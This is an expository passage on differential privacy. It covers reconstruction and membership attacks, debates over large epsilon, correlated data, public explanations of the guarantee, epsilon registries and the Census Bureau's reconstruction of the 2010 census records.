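This accounting shows how the noise for differential privacy compares with the error that stops reconstruction. Suppose a curator has records on 10,000 people and wants to answer 10,000 counting queries. One person can change every count by 1, so Δ is √10,000, or 100. With a budget of ρ = 0.5,

0.5 = 100²/(2σ²), which gives σ = 100.

The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 100, which is the square root of the number of people. The efficient reconstruction attacks need errors well below that level and start to fail when errors reach it.

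Dwork and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, differential privacy requires no extra error. A curator who answers that many arbitrary questions must add errors of roughly this size anyway to stop an attacker from recovering nearly all of the secrets, and errors of this size can also protect each person. The match holds only up to constant factors, and only for about as many questions as people. With 100 questions, the same privacy budget requires noise of 10, although 100 counts could never reveal 10,000 secrets. In that case, the noise protects against differencing and membership attacks instead.

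They find a similar match for membership attacks. If the noise in each count is a fixed percentage of *n*, the number of people, a curator can answer on the order of *n*² questions before ρ becomes large. The attacks that work against any roughly accurate averages need somewhat more than *n*² averages.

If people's secrets are coin tosses, no attacker can expect to recover more than 69% of them from the 10,000 noisy counts. Suppose the attacker already knows everyone's secret except one woman's. The two possible lists of true answers are at most 100 apart, and the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of 100. The attacker therefore has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most one standard deviation apart. The best method is to guess whichever centre is nearer, which is right at most 69% of the time. With a standard deviation of 50 the limit rises to 84%,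 and with 10 it is practically 100%.

The (ε, δ) guarantee for the same release gives a much weaker limit. With an ε of 4.9, an attacker could be right up to about 99.3% of the time. Both limits are correct, but the ε limit has to cover every mechanism with that ε, including some that leak far more than this one.

### The dispute over large ε

At ε = 8, the general limit allows an attacker's certainty to rise from 50% to 99.97%, which is hardly a limit. Companies have nevertheless used values of 7 or more, and the Census Bureau chose a large value too, as a later section explains. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that training with ε = 8 or more has been very effective against the best membership attacks researchers have tried.

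Critics answer that an ε this large no longer guarantees privacy. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports applications with ε values above 50, and argues that their operators have to test for leaks themselves. The main attraction of a mathematical definition was that curators would not need such tests. Based on attack experiments on differentially private models, *Stolen Memories* (2019) warns that the benefits of large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

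Part of this dispute comes from treating all mechanisms with the same ε alike. Randomised response with ε = 8 publishes the truth 99.97% of the time, so the general limit is exact for it. A single count with Laplace noise at ε = 8 is almost as exposed. The noise has a scale of ⅛, so an employer who rounds the answer to the nearest whole number gets the exact count 98% of the time, and could still tell 417 from 418. For thousands of answers with normal noise, a much lower limit, such as the 69% above, can be proved from the mechanism itself, without assuming anything about what attackers know or how clever they are. A curator with a large ε can therefore make a sound case by publishing the kind of noise and the value of ρ, but not by publishing ε alone.

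Lowy and colleagues defend large values of ε in a different way, by assuming that attackers know less. Differential privacy protects a person even from someone who has every other record. The attacker in their analysis knows only a pool of 2*n* people from which the curator drew *n* at random, and tries to work out whether a particular person was drawn. They tested a mechanism that picks an answer at random, favouring answers that fit the data well. For some simulated populations, its ε against this attacker was 75 times smaller than its official ε. An official ε of 7.5 would then correspond to 0.1 against this attacker, who would be right at most 52.5% of the time.

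This plausibly explains why real attacks do so badly, but it is a weaker basis for a promise. In their simulations the advantage shrank as the data became more spread out, because unusual people are easier to detect. The curator also can't control what attackers know.

A third way to interpret ε is to measure it. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends the parameter partly by arguing that researchers can compare it with the success of real attacks. To audit ε, they run a membership attack many times and count its errors. If the attack correctly identifies 20% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, the first limit in this section implies that ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3, ignoring the small effect of δ. A curator's claim that ε is 1 would then be false.

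An audit can prove that a mechanism leaks but not that it is safe. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* warns that a better attack could overturn any reassuring result. Small audits also cannot detect large values of ε. In *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that generate text with differential privacy, each attack run scores about 50 members and 50 non-members. The lowest nonzero error rate one run can record is 1 in 50, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.9, so a single run of that size that finds no sign of ε = 8 is no evidence that the true value is lower.

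## What the guarantee does not promise

Even a very small ε does not stop readers from learning private facts about people. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard that would prevent this, under which a disclosure occurs if a release lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, restate this as the goal that access to a database should teach a reader nothing about an individual that they could not learn without it.

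Dalenius thought that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" because it would restrict too severely which statistics an agency could release (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*). Dwork and Naor later proved that it is impossible if the released statistics are to be useful.

### Why a useful release cannot meet Dalenius's goal

A well-known example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker has read that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little from that fact alone, but can combine it with the database's average to work out her height. This works even if she is neither in the database nor Lithuanian.

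The general argument needs only a release from which readers learn something they could not predict, a secret they could not guess from the release alone, and an attacker with the right auxiliary information. Suppose a hospital is about to announce whether most patients on a new drug recovered, and outsiders consider both answers equally likely. Someone who has seen the data sends the attacker one word about a woman named Ann. The word is "same" if Ann is ill and most patients recovered, or if she is healthy and most did not. Otherwise it is "different". The word reveals nothing about Ann until the announcement, when the attacker can use it to work out her diagnosis with certainty. The hospital's finding serves as a one-time pad, the cryptographers' term for a random key that hides a message in this way.

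A longer secret needs a longer key. By Dwork and Naor's formula, a release needs about 100 unpredictable bits to hide a 20-bit secret, roughly a six-digit number, with an error of one in a million. Ten independent counts would supply those bits if each were equally likely to take any of 1,024 values. The argument also holds when the answers are noisy, because Dwork and Naor use a technique based on error-correcting codes that lets the attacker rebuild the same key from slightly wrong answers.

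A curator could meet Dalenius's goal by publishing nothing or only random digits, but neither would be useful.

The attacker is easier to object to, because someone who knows Ann's diagnosis and wants to expose her could announce it without a code word. Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived". They claim only that no useful mechanism can prevent disclosure for every possible state of an attacker's prior knowledge. A curator who wants more has to assume something about attackers. Machanavajjhala (2012), in *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, writes that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what attackers know.

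One can also deny that the height example is a breach of privacy. Much of the later argument depends on whether it is one, and that question is clearer in an example that doesn't need a contrived attacker.

### The smoker and her insurer

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, imagine a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. An insurer that did not know of the link reads the results, raises its premiums for smokers and lowers them for everyone else. The insurer knows that Alice smokes, so she pays more. The study has taught the insurer something about her health, which is a disclosure by Dalenius's standard, but the insurer learns the same thing about smokers who never took part and raises their premiums too.

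Suppose the study satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1, and that if Alice takes part, there is a 95% chance that the result will lead the insurer to raise her premium. That leaves a 5% chance that it won't. Without her record, that chance could be at most 5% × e^0.1, or about 5.5%. Staying out would therefore lower her risk of a higher premium by at most about half a percentage point.

Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry replaced Dalenius's promise with another, that any outcome should be almost as likely whether or not a person's record is in the data. Something bad may still happen to her after the release, but the presence of her record will not be the cause, and she gains almost nothing by refusing to take part or by lying.

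### Relatives, households and towns

The promise covers one person's record, so it does least for people whose information also sits in other people's records.

Tschantz and colleagues describe a mother, Ada, and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. If only Byron joins, his record still contains information about her genes. If both join, her genes affect the result through two records. With ε = 0.5, her own record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65, but whether she carries the disease can change it by a factor of up to 2.7. If Byron posts his whole genome online, he reveals about half of hers, and adding noise to the survey results cannot prevent that.

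A contagious disease makes records even more strongly correlated. Suppose a flu infects either all five people at an address or none of them, with equal probability, and a neighbour asks how many of them are ill. With ε = 0.5, the curator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2. If the neighbour guesses "ill" whenever the published number exceeds 2.5, the guess is right 86% of the time. For someone who lives alone, the best guess would be right 61% of the time. If one of the five withdraws her record, the neighbour's best guess about whether she is ill is still right 82% of the time.

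The curator can fix this by making the household the unit of privacy. Adding five times as much noise brings the neighbour's confidence back to 61%, and counts for a whole city are large enough to remain useful with that much noise.

No such repair exists for a town. Suppose all 500 residents have raised blood lead levels because they share a water supply. A count with ε = 0.5 might come out as 498, and anyone who knows that Ann lives there can infer that she almost certainly has raised levels too. If she had refused the blood test, the count would have been about 497 and the inference would have been the same. Hiding what the whole town shares would take noise with a scale of 1,000, twice the count itself. Dwork (2007), in *Ask a Better Question, Get a Better Answer*, calls it essential that protection weakens as groups grow. The curator can still decide that figures for this town are too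 harmful to publish, but ε does not help with that decision.

When a patient with many records is poorly protected, the cause is a mistake in choosing the unit to protect, not a limit of the guarantee itself. If a clinic treats each visit as a separate unit, its ε means little for a woman who came 12 times, as an earlier section showed. The guarantee then fails to do even what it promises, because withdrawing her data means withdrawing all 12 records. The accepted remedy is to protect the patient instead of the visit.

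### The objection from correlated data

Ada's family and the household with flu illustrate an objection that Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised in their 2011 paper *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Advocates had claimed that differential privacy makes no assumptions about how the data were generated. Kifer and Machanavajjhala replied that a good definition should "hide the evidence of an individual's participation in the data generating process", and that deleting a person's record does so only if the person left no traces in other records.

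"No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" gives the example of a social network. Bob joins and introduces Alice to Charlie, who become friends. A curator who protects Bob's account and every link attached to it leaves the link between Alice and Charlie in the data. That link exists because Bob joined, so his influence on the data extends beyond what the curator counts as his.

The objection also undermines the common reassurance that differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows every record but one, because an attacker who knows less can learn more. In the flu example, an attacker who knows that the other four members of the household are ill already knows about the fifth. An attacker who knows nothing about the family can go from 50% to as much as 92% certainty, although the usual formula gives a limit of 62% for ε = 0.5. That formula, which also produced the earlier table of beliefs,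 requires each person's record to be independent of everybody else's.

According to Tschantz and colleagues, Yang and colleagues defined a stronger property than differential privacy in 2015. It limits what an attacker can learn about a person, however many of the other records the attacker knows. Differential privacy implies this property if the records are independent, but may not otherwise.

In 2014 Xi He and colleagues pointed out that publicly known constraints on the data can create correlations, just as biology and friendship can. Suppose a company has already published the exact differences between the numbers of sick staff at its 100 branches. It then publishes the 100 numbers with Laplace noise and ε = 0.5, which gives each a typical error of 2.8. But the known differences turn every noisy number into an estimate of the same unknown number, and the average of 100 such estimates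 has a typical error of only 0.28. Rounding that average gives the exact figure about 92% of the time, and the differences then reveal the other 99 figures. An attacker who knows the health of everyone at Ann's branch except Ann can then work out hers. The exact differences caused most of this disclosure, but a curator who looked only at the ε of the second release would have had no warning.

In a 2012 follow-up paper, Kifer and Machanavajjhala wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth" and set out to prove that differential privacy assumes independent records. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, presented that view to a wider audience, and McSherry disputed it in the comments.

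### Two replies

Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "if her record were different". Suppose an analyst learns that Ada's record says she is ill. The analyst will expect Byron's record to say that he is ill too, and the survey's result to reflect both. Now suppose that Ada is healthy but ticks the wrong box. This changes her record but not Byron's, because her mistake has no effect on his form. In the first case the analyst observes a record, and in the second somebody alters it. Statisticians make the same distinction between a correlation and the effect of a treatment in a randomised trial.

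Tschantz and colleagues prove that a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when, for every population, altering one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most eᵋ. The population can contain any correlations, so the definition does not assume that records are independent. The limit does not cover a change to Ada's genes before Byron's birth, because that could have changed his record as well as hers.

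Kasiviswanathan and Smith reach a similar conclusion by following what an attacker believes. Their attacker starts with any beliefs whatever about the whole dataset, which may include knowledge of family ties, contagion or earlier releases. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the attacker gives to dataset *x* beforehand. After seeing output *t*, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in *x* = Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*] × *b*(*x*) ÷ (sum over all datasets *z* of Pr[*M*(*z*) = *t*] × *b*(*z*)).

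Suppose the curator had replaced Alice's record with a fixed dummy before running the mechanism, and the attacker knew this and saw the same output. Every probability in the formula would change by a factor of at most eᵋ. The top of the fraction could rise by a factor of eᵋ while the bottom fell by the same factor, or the reverse, so the attacker's belief would change by a factor of at most e²ᵋ, which is 1.22 when ε = 0.1. If the insurer would put Alice's chance of lung disease at 30% after a study without her record, it would put it at no more than 37% after a study that included her record and had the same result.

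The proof compares two beliefs the insurer could hold after the study, so it needs no assumption about correlations. Both beliefs may be far from what the insurer thought before the study. When the curator allows a nonzero δ, Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the guarantee stays meaningful if δ is below about ε² divided by the number of people. For 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, that limit is about one in a million.

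### Where the two sides still part

Both sides accept this mathematics but disagree about what privacy covers. McSherry distinguishes secrets that come *from* a person, which she could withhold, from secrets *about* her, which others may be able to infer without her help. He argues that she has a right to control only the first, because a right to block every inference would also block science. He challenged the critics to explain why such a right should count as privacy. Tschantz and colleagues knew of no published answer when they revised their paper in 2019.

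The critics still have a good case, because a person can suffer the same harm whether or not they take part. Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If they had trained it with differential privacy, each participant's photograph would have made almost no difference to the model, but anyone with the model could still apply it to a photograph of a participant or a stranger. One person's refusal to take part would protect nobody, so a worried person would have to persuade many others to refuse as well. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the causal view suits one person deciding whether to join, and that the critics' view suits the participants deciding together.

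Differential privacy, then, does not work only for independent records. But a curator should not tell people that attackers will learn almost nothing about them, unless the curator has reason to think that other people's records reveal little about them. Bob's case remains unsettled either way, because somebody still has to decide whether a friendship he brought about is part of his data.

Definitions that assume more realistic attackers have flaws too. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) argues that an attacker who knows all but one record is usually far stronger than real ones, and that planning for such an attacker reduces accuracy. It also finds that earlier definitions for less informed attackers have problems when data are correlated. Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, gives the example of a definition that counts a mechanism as private if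 a simulator that lacks a person's record can produce nearly the same output. If every record has an exact duplicate, the simulator can replace the missing record by copying its duplicate, so publishing the raw data counts as private.

### Encryption, access control, federated learning and anonymisation

Dwork and Naor note that encryption can achieve for messages almost exactly what Dalenius wanted for statistics, because the key separates the intended reader from the eavesdropper. With a published statistic, the intended reader and the attacker are the same person, so a key cannot separate them.

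Differential privacy limits what a database's answers reveal to whoever receives them. It does not determine who may query the database; access control does that. The employer who learned of one employee's illness from the totals 417 and 418 had permission to ask for both.

In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared machine-learning model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. This keeps the raw records where they are but doesn't limit what the changes or the finished model reveal about them, so developers who want such a limit also have to add noise.

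Differential privacy does not guarantee that a release is legally anonymous. Under European Union data protection law, information is anonymous if nobody could identify the people it describes by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Lawyers therefore have to judge the published data together with the tools and other sources available at the time, whereas ε describes the curator's procedure and does not depend on what attackers have. A release with ε = 50 is differentially private, but readers may still be able to pick out individuals in it. Conversely, a country's exact population total would ordinarily count as anonymous, though publishing it is not differentially private.

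## How the guarantee is explained to the public

Most people whose records are in a dataset see a sentence or two about differential privacy from an agency, a company or a newspaper, but never its definition. A useful explanation would cover what the method protects, whom it protects them from, and how large ε is.

### What the main accounts promise

Dwork and Roth open their textbook with a promise from the data curator: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" if you let a study use your data, whatever other information exists. Dwork (2011), *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, used nearly the same words earlier. The textbook then qualifies the promise by explaining that results are only "essentially" as likely with a person's data as without it, where ε limits how much the likelihoods can differ.

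According to Vadhan, an attacker who sees a differentially private result learns roughly as much about a person as they could have learned from everyone else's data. This means nobody can use the result to single out a person in the dataset, even for a good purpose such as finding a candidate for a drug trial.

*Differential privacy* (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2018) is a primer for readers without mathematical training. In a working version, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) compare the real study with an imagined "opt-out scenario", in which the researchers run the same analysis without one participant's data. Differential privacy limits how much the two can differ.

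Two government bodies have also published guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidelines in December 2023 and the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, covers the method in *Differential privacy*, which it is reviewing because of a change in the law.

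| Account | What it protects | From whom | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and Roth | People from being affected by the use of their data | Anyone, whatever other data they have | Smaller is better |
| Vadhan | Information specific to one person or a small group | Anyone, with any other data and any computer | A small constant, such as 0.1 |
| Nissim and colleagues | Information that nobody could infer without the person's data | Anyone who sees the results | About 0.001 to 1 |
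| NIST's 2023 draft | The chance of any outcome, which stays "about the same" | Anyone who sees the results, but not thieves of the raw data | 1 or less is strong, and larger values are uncertain |
| ICO | Whether a person's data were used, and what the results reveal about them | Any third party | No value, but the risk of identification must be remote |

Company systems differ most in whom they protect people from. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, report that Apple uses differential privacy to count which emojis people type, and Google uses it to collect crash reports from Chrome. Both use the local model, so the company never receives the exact data. Uber, which needs its riders' exact locations to run its service, uses the central model to stop its own analysts from stalking customers.

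In December 2019 Cummings and colleagues collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy (36 from industry, 30 from the media and 10 from academic work). Most did not show whether a system used the central or the local model, and for company systems the researchers generally had to check technical documentation to find out. One description, from the *New York Times*, named Apple, Google and the Census Bureau as using the method to "limit the amount of personal information that is shared with an organization". That fits Apple, but the Census Bureau collects everyone's exact answers and adds noise only to what it publishes.

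### "The result is the same whether or not you take part"

This phrase is wrong as it stands, because the result varies from run to run. NIST's draft instead states that the probability of each result stays about the same. That is accurate when ε is small, but at ε = 8, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability by a factor of almost 3,000.

In the primer's example, Gertrude is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer sets her yearly premium by multiplying the policy's value by its estimate of her chance of dying that year. A medical study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate from 1% to 2% and her premium from $1,000 to $2,000. She would have paid the higher premium even if she had stayed out of the study.

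Suppose she does take part, and the tests show that she has a 50% chance of dying. An insurer that saw the raw data could charge her more than $50,000. If the researchers publish only results with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise from 2% to at most 2.02%, so taking part costs her at most $20. This is slightly too low as a guarantee. Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved a bound that holds whatever the insurer believes about how her record relates to other people's, and it gives about $40.

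The example works well because ε is small. At ε = 1, the primer's table puts the insurer's highest possible estimate at 5.26%, so taking part could raise her premium by $3,260. At ε = 8, the same formula gives 98%. The premium at that estimate would be higher than the one the insurer would charge after reading her file, so she would learn nothing from the guarantee.

The promise also covers only the published results. NIST's draft warns that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" it.

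### "Your data cannot be identified"

When NIST released its draft guidelines on differential privacy, Naomi Lefkovitz, one of the editors, said that organisations could use the technology to publish analyses "without being able to identify any individuals within the dataset", according to Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023). She added that the technology was still maturing and carried risks. In its announcement of the final version, NIST gave a software vendor's guarantee that re-identification would be "impossible" as an example of the claims the guidelines should help organisations assess.

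The phrase is false as a general statement. The definition limits how much an attacker's confidence can grow, and it rules nothing out unless ε is 0. NIST's draft tries to justify a stronger claim by arguing that an attacker cannot re-identify someone whose data are missing, and therefore cannot do so when the data are present. That is correct for a mechanism with δ = 0 if re-identification means that the output contains the person's record. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who makes an educated guess, which at ε = 8 could be almost certain to be right.

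A weaker claim does hold. Netflix once published film ratings without subscribers' names, and researchers identified some subscribers by matching the ratings against reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth point out that with differential privacy, the Internet Movie Database would help an attacker no more against a subscriber whose ratings were in the Netflix data than against one whose ratings were not. As with their textbook's other promises, "no more" means "not much more" when ε is small.

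The ICO uses the phrase "plausible deniability", meaning that nobody can be confident that a particular person is in the data. How plausible a denial is also depends on ε. With randomised response at ε = 8, nearly every published answer is true, so few readers would believe a denial.

The ICO also calls differential privacy "a property of a dataset", but by definition it is a property of the mechanism. The mistake could mislead a curator into thinking that a dataset, once protected, stays protected. The ICO contradicts this in its own advice, where it explains that a curator who uses an ε of 1 for each yearly update has used a total of 5 after five years.

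### "Noise is added to protect you"

This is true of almost every system that uses the method, but it tells people very little, because any amount of noise would make it true. The ICO's example of the local model shows the problem. A phone maker wants to know how many minutes a month its customers use their phones. Each phone adds a random number, very probably between −50 and +50, to its total and sends only the sum, so a phone used for 300 minutes might report 250.

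The noise hides the exact figure, but local differential privacy also limits how well a report can distinguish any two values a customer could have, including 0 minutes and 300. If "very probably" means 95% of the time, Laplace noise with a scale of about 17 fits the description, and ε for 0 versus 300 minutes is 300/17, or about 18. A report could then be up to 66 million times more likely under one value than the other. In practice, the phone maker would learn who hardly uses their phone and who uses it constantly. To reduce ε to 1 over that range, each phone would need to add noise with a scale of 300.

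### What people think they are promised

In two surveys of 2,424 American workers on the website Mechanical Turk, Cummings and colleagues tested how such phrases affect people. Each respondent imagined being asked to give either their salary to a pay transparency campaign or their medical records to a research charity.

The first survey, of 1,216 people, asked which kinds of disclosure they would want to know more about before deciding whether to share their data. About 60% chose the organisation passing their data to others, 55% the organisation itself seeing it, and 52% hackers. Only 41% chose charts or graphs that reveal their information, although this is the only one of the six listed disclosures that a typical central system prevents. When the researchers told people who worried about hackers that there was no risk of a hack, their odds of agreeing to share were three times those of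 people told that the risk was high. Similar reassurance about graphs made no significant difference.

In the second survey, 1,208 people saw either no mention of privacy protection or one of six descriptions, which the researchers had based on the 76 they collected. One description said that individuals "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn their information, and 1.9 times the odds of believing that the police could not get it with a court order, compared with people who saw no description. Both beliefs are correct for the local model but false for a typical central system. A description of the technique that mentioned only statistical noise also roughly doubled the odds of believing that a hacker would fail.

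A description can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Respondents were right about fewer than half of the disclosures if the system was local, and about half if it was central. None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a description often addressed a risk its reader wasn't worried about. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that differential privacy did increase willingness to share, but it used longer explanations, showed them again to people who misunderstood, and excluded those who still did not understand. Both results are plausible, since nobody outside a laboratory checks whether a customer has understood a privacy notice. But both studies asked people how they would respond to imaginary requests, and they recruited online workers, who are younger and better educated than the public.

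Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (2023) that curators should state the implications explicitly and concretely. For a central system, that would mean telling people that a hacker or a court could still obtain their exact answers. They published a longer study of the two models, *Models Matter*, in 2025.

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of explaining ε in a survey of 963 people. Two gave the odds, in words or in a picture, and the third showed examples of noisy results. The odds tell people how many of 100 possible results would lead someone to believe a certain thing about them if they took part, and how many if they did not. With ε = 0.5, for example, the number could rise from 38 in 100 without a person's data to at most 62 in 100 with it.

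People who saw the odds judged the risk more accurately than those who saw examples or a standard description without ε. People given information about ε were also more willing to share data than those who read the standard description, and their willingness fell as ε grew. This is a better result than raising trust alone, because people responded to how much protection they would get. It also removes a common excuse for leaving ε out, that the public could not use it.

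*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* offers separate wordings for audiences with different technical backgrounds. One tells participants that a knowledgeable attacker's beliefs can, with high probability, change by only a "pre-determined amount". That is accurate, but without the amount it tells them no more than the older descriptions did. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) describes a method in which an agency first decides how much taking part may raise the odds that an attacker learns someone's record, such as threefold. The agency then finds an ε that keeps to that limit whatever the attacker knew beforehand, and could tell participants the limit.

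### The "Fool's Gold" dispute

In the law journal article *Fool's Gold* (2014), Jane Bambauer, Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Rathindra Sarathy criticized how researchers promote differential privacy and argued that legal scholars had embraced it too readily. Their opening example is a doctor who queries a patient database and cannot interpret the answer, because "the true values could be almost anything". They concluded that the method is "either not practicable or not novel".

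Anand Sarwate, who works on differential privacy, responded in a blog post, *An exercise in careful misreading*. He mainly objects that the article treats one mechanism, which adds noise to each answer, as if it were the whole definition, and so ignores more accurate mechanisms and better ways to track the total privacy loss over many queries. He also objects that someone who knows the distribution of the noise can work out how far off an answer is likely to be. For example, with ε = 0.1, Laplace noise leaves a count within 30 of the truth 95% of the time. An error of that size makes the answer useless if the doctor is asking about four patients, but hardly matters if she is asking about 4,000.

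Commenters on the post pointed out a plain error. The article emphasizes that Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack needs a question about every possible group, but the same 2003 paper also describes an efficient attack that needs far fewer questions.

Other commenters agreed with the article. One, who does medical research, called the method's assumptions too extreme, because an attacker who already has 99,999,999 of 100 million hospital visits learns nothing important from the last one. But curators also need noise against attackers who know far less. The employer who compared 417 with 418 knew only a hiring date, and hiding one person from that employer takes the same kind of noise. Another commenter found the privacy budget impractical. That objection has held up better, since NIST's draft still described how to set ε as an open question nine years later.

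Sarwate agreed with the article that differential privacy is probably not the best solution to every data-sharing problem. The article's claim that differential privacy is "not practicable or not novel" is too sweeping, but small groups do present a choice like this, because a small ε makes the answers useless and a large one gives little protection. The Vanderbilt law journal that published *Fool's Gold* published the primer by Wood and colleagues four years later. *Epsilon-Differential Privacy, and a Two-Step Test for Quantifying Reidentification Risk* (Reitinger and Deshpande, 2023) proposes a legal test based on ε.

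### Publishing ε

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed that organisations publish their choices of ε in a shared "Epsilon Registry", so that practitioners could learn from one another. Publishing ε would not weaken the protection, since the guarantee holds even if attackers know ε and the exact mechanism.

For several years, the closest thing to a registry of differential privacy deployments was a list that Damien Desfontaines kept on his blog. In 2024 the start-up Oblivious began a prototype, and OpenDP, the open-source project based at Harvard, now hosts a registry with over 30 entries, each a "deployment card" that describes one system. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for NIST to take over the registry through a public working group. Another option is a privacy label, like the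 labels on food packaging, and *We Need a Standard* (2025) uses the views of experts to work towards one.

Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection, but it could also do the opposite. They note that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks, and a company that sees others using an ε of 8 may decide that 8 is normal. The registry also can't include systems whose operators disclose nothing, which may well be the weakest.

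A published ε is also easy to misread. NIST's draft gives the example of a system with ρ = 0.1, where ρ is the privacy parameter in zero-concentrated differential privacy. Its operator could truthfully report ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The draft therefore recommends publishing the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

The unit of privacy matters even more. If two clinics both publish ε = 1, but one protects each visit and the other each patient, only the second hides that a woman came every month. A registry entry therefore needs to state ε, the unit, the period the privacy budget covers and the model. Even a complete entry records only the operator's claims, so outsiders need the code or an audit to check that the software adds the noise it should.

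## The United States census: reconstruction, noise and the 2026 ban

In 2010 the United States Census Bureau counted 308,745,538 people and published more than 150 billion statistics about them, almost 500 for each person. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. Its researchers later used the published statistics to reconstruct most of the records behind them, and the Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned it from adding noise to its statistics.

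### The attack on the 2010 tables

Many of the 2010 tables describe single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person. The Bureau's main protection was to swap some households' records between areas before making the tables. It treated the swapped file as confidential. When it published individual records from the file, it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It did not apply these limits to the tables, because it assumed that combining people into totals would hide them.

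Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The paper first circulated as *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. Its lead author, John Abowd, had been the Bureau's chief scientist.

The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These classify residents by two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of races, and whether they are Hispanic, which makes 9,576 possible kinds of resident. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each kind in a block, which must be whole numbers of zero or more. Every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. For example, if a block has three women aged 55 to 59, the unknowns for women of that age, over every race and ethnicity, add up to 3. Commercial integer programming software then searches for whole numbers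 that satisfy all the equations for a block.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables give their sexes and age groups, and show that 12 were Black, four were white and none was Hispanic. Another table lists the white residents as one man aged 67 to 69, one woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. The other 12 must be Black, so all 16 records are known.

For larger blocks, many sets of records might fit the tables, and an attacker could not tell which was right. The researchers therefore ran a second program to find how much two solutions for the same block could differ. They found that 70% of the populated blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records could differ between the researchers' solution and any other. An attacker can run the same check using only the published tables, and so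 can learn which blocks have a single solution.

The researchers also compared the rebuilt records with the real answers, which only insiders can do. For 91.9% of the records, a real person in the same block had the same sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The share fell to 46.6% when the exact age had to match. Swapping had done little to prevent this, since the swapped file matched 96.4% of the real records by age group.

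To attach names, the researchers used databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. If a person in the databases had the same block, sex and age as a rebuilt record, the researchers gave that person the record's race and ethnicity. They made 166 million such links and confirmed 68.5 million of them, or 41.2%, against the real answers. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. When the researchers instead used correct blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, they confirmed 208.5 million links, or 77.9% of the links they made.

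### How much guessing achieves

In the Bureau's earlier published version of these results, which Desfontaines explains in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*, 46% of the rebuilt records matched exactly, and the Bureau confirmed the links for 52 million people. In 2022, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, asked how many matches chance alone would produce. They invented people with random ages and sexes, and 52.6% of them matched somebody in their block. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, most of the Bureau's 46%.

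Abowd and colleagues' own figures strengthen the objection. An attacker who uses the rebuilt races makes 68.5 million correct links, fewer than the 76.3 million an attacker would make by assuming that each person has the block's most common race and ethnicity.

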